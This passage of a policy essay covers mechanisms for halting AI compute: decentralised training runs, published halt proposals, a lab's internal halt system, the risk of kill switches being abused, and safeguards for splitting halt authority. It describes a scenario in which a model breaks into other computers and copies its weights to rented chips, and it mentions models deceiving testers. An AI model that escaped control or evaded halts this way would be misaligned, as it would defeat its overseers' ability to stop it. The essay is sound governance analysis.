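| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Over the internet, at least eight B200s per participant |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | – | At most 4 × 10^22 a month | 48 A100s in five American data centres |
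| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Home computers and rented chips |
| Grok 4, 2025 | – | – | About 5 × 10^26 | Large central cluster |

The Grok 4 figure is from Epoch AI, and the Pluralis run, a test of a new system, is from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. The TAO Daily newsletter article *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced, and it has the most parameters. But even at full speed, its 48 older chips would need about a year to do as many operations as Covenant-72B took. The chips reached roughly 65% of the speed of central training.

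Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The gap to the newest models is probably wider. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which would be 2,700 times as many as Covenant-72B used.

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for training over the internet had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, training over the internet would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the organisers of such runs can gather enough chips this decade.

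These networks can also depend on a common supplier. Covenant's participants exchanged their results through Cloudflare's storage, so Cloudflare could presumably have interrupted the whole run until they found another provider. For now, a frontier lab that wants to survive losing a cloud provider would do better to link a few large sites than thousands of small ones.

### Why people want a way to stop compute

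If a model in training starts breaking into other computers, the lab can stop the run itself and probably would. An outside party's power to stop compute matters if the lab doesn't notice, disagrees about the danger or fears that a rival will overtake it. It also matters if the model has copied its weights to rented chips elsewhere, since the lab doesn't control those machines. Each copy may need only a few dozen chips, and someone would have to find every copy to stop the model.

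Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, compare five plans for stopping dangerous AI work, including two of their own. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose another, the "Compute Pause Button".

| Plan | What it would stop | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
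| Last-minute Wake-up | Dangerous AI work worldwide, after a disaster | Emergency shutdown, then monitoring of chips and limits on research | Dangerous models may already have spread |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Production of new AI chips | Shutting advanced chip factories and checking that they stay shut | Existing chips keep running |
| A Narrow Path | Superintelligence, for 20 years | A treaty, and licences based on training compute | Rival states have to agree |
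| Keep the Future Human | AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people | Compute limits built into chips | The hardware needs years of work |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Another state's dangerous project | Spying and credible threats of sabotage | A threat could lead to war |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a set amount of compute | A chip registry, customer checks, production quotas and limits in hardware | Better algorithms keep making the limit outdated |

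Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly lower the limit, using tests of how much ability a given amount of compute produces. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger because nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of.

Crude methods of controlling compute are much closer to ready than precise ones. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres, restricting what happens in them or shutting chip factories. They rate the readiness of controls inside the chips as low. Such controls could stop a forbidden training run while letting a hospital's model continue. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion and adds that these controls are practical only while a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips, a period that could end before the controls are ready.

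In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four include kill switches, and four require an authority's approval before training. They argue that if every chip is in a monitored building, inspectors can always fall back on cutting its power.

Finding all the buildings is harder. Epoch AI has located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site of that size would need about nine and a half months to do 10^26 operations. That is slow for a frontier lab, but a patient government could accept it, and better algorithms will shorten the time needed to train an equally capable model.

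Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether a halt is technically possible, leaving out law, commerce and national sovereignty. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI once it exists would require even more intrusive measures. This is a reasonable argument for building some kind of halt mechanism early, but it doesn't settle who should control it.

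### OpenAI's internal halt system

By November 2026 OpenAI had an internal system for halting its own AI jobs. Such a system can act faster and more precisely than a cloud company or government could, because OpenAI knows which job is running which model. It is also nearly useless for attacking a rival, since it works only on OpenAI's own jobs. But OpenAI's managers decide when to use it, and it can't stop a copy of a model on someone else's machines.

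An outside authority could use such a system without controlling the chips. The authority would order the lab to stop a specific job, and turn to the cloud company only if the lab refused or failed to do so. Other jobs would continue. The authority would not need to know how the lab's software works, but it would need a way to confirm that the job had stopped, such as the cloud's power and network readings.

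### How one group could use the brake against its rivals

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Coup leaders have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. AI systems that do those people's work would make their help unnecessary. The danger is greatest if only a few people have access to the most capable systems, so the paper recommends sharing access and oversight among several parties.

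The power to stop compute could give one group exclusive access to AI. If a group controls one of five equal labs, it has a fifth of their combined compute. If it can also switch off the other four, it has all the compute still running, and its opponents lose the AI they might have used to detect or resist it.

Supporters of a brake can reply that governments already have similar powers, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed, so a formal procedure would restrain officials more than help them.

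In that dispute, though, Amazon, Google and Microsoft ignored Hegseth's broadest order and kept renting chips to Anthropic. They could not have refused if every chip had contained a switch that officials could operate remotely. Whether a formal brake makes abuse easier therefore depends largely on how many people still have to cooperate.

Remote switches also have a security problem. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that building one into a chip would give hackers and hostile states a way to attack it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese officials had just questioned it about alleged back doors. But the argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives, because an attacker who stole the codes could stop every lab at once.

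Reber compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government proposed in 1993. It would have let officials with legal authorisation decode people's calls. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could decode calls alone. But one agency was in the Commerce Department and the other in the Treasury, so both answered to the same president. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to defeat the decoding feature, and the government later abandoned the chip.

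### Ways to divide the authority

Six safeguards could make a brake harder to abuse. Some would delay an emergency stop by days, and others wouldn't delay it at all.

| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | Delay to an emergency stop | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of several bodies | One official or supplier acting alone | Minutes to hours, if members are on call | Appoint allies to all of them |
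| Published triggers | Stops for vague or invented reasons | None if the trigger is automatic, hours if people must judge the evidence | Write a trigger that fits one rival |
| Time limits | A temporary stop that becomes permanent | None | Keep renewing it |
| Court review | Stops without legal grounds, or meant as punishment | Days or weeks if a court rules first, none if it rules afterwards | Withhold evidence as secret |
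| Equal application to all labs | Switching off rivals while a favoured lab continues | Little in law, but officials may hesitate to stop everyone | Set a limit just above the favoured lab's needs |
| Separation of funder from supplier | Using grants and chips together to make a lab obey | None if an independent body can order the stop | Put the same people in charge of both |

Requiring several bodies to agree doesn't have to make the power to stop compute less reliable. Suppose each of three bodies has a 90% chance of approving a needed stop and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one, and each judges independently.

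| Rule | Approves a needed stop | Approves an abusive stop |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 10% |
| Two of three must agree | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree is better than relying on one on both counts, and it is faster than requiring all three. If the bodies take ten minutes, 40 minutes and five hours to agree to a stop, two will have agreed after 40 minutes, but all three only after five hours. The advantage depends on the bodies being independent. If there is a 5% chance that one faction controls all three, the risk of an abusive stop under the two-of-three rule rises from 2.8% to 7.7%. The Clipper chip's two agencies would have been a poor choice because they were not independent enough.

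Published triggers work best when a machine can measure them. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide whether the fall was serious. A training run above a fixed amount of compute could be a similar trigger. Whether a model is deceiving its testers is harder to measure, and a new kind of danger might not match any trigger. An emergency rule probably needs some room for judgement, which the other safeguards would have to limit.

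A time limit works only if renewal is harder than the first order. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it every year in 2025. One body could order a three-day compute halt, but two of the three bodies would have to approve any extension. A separate limit on repeat orders would keep officials from ordering a new halt each time one expired.

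Courts can review an emergency order after it takes effect. Under American surveillance law, for example, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before getting a court order, but must apply for one within seven days. The same deadline for compute halts would not delay a halt, but it would limit the time a lab loses to an unlawful order only if the court also had to rule quickly.

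Stopping every lab equally is most useful for a general halt. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone, so a rule that binds every lab might get cooperation that a rule for one lab would not. Equal treatment works badly when only lab A has lost control of its model, because stopping labs B and C adds nothing to safety and might switch off the systems that could help find the missing copies. A fairer rule then is to apply the same trigger to every lab and stop only those that meet it.

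South Korea's science ministry shows why separating the funder from the supplier would help. The ministry funded the teams in its AI contest, arranged their chips and decided who stayed, so a team that displeased it could lose its funding, chips and place at once. A separate computing centre with fixed contracts could keep a team's chips running until an independent body ordered a halt. The ministry could still end the team's grant, but the team would have time to find other funding.

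These safeguards can be combined without much delay. A duty officer would order the lab to stop one job on one of the published grounds, and the lab would do so with its own halt system. The order would lapse after three days unless two of three independent bodies extended it, and a court would have to rule within another week. If the lab refused, its cloud providers would receive the same order. Suppliers could agree in their contracts to suspend a lab for safety reasons only on such an order, so that a rival such as Musk wouldn't decide what counts as harm to humanity. They would keep their ordinary rights to act over unpaid bills and attacks on their systems.

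Under these rules, Hegseth's post of February 2026 would have failed at the first step, because a contract dispute isn't a danger from a training run or a runaway model. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might still have taken effect within two hours, if the rules' trigger covered a serious jailbreak. Officials would then have needed a second body's consent to keep the order in force beyond three days; it actually lasted about two and a half weeks.

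Rules like these restrain officials who are willing to follow them. If a government ignores them, a lab's last protection is that staff at a cloud company or data centre have to carry out the order to stop its compute, and can refuse. This is a reason to leave shutdowns to those staff instead of building a shutdown mechanism into the chips, even though stopping compute would then take longer and some staff might refuse a justified order.
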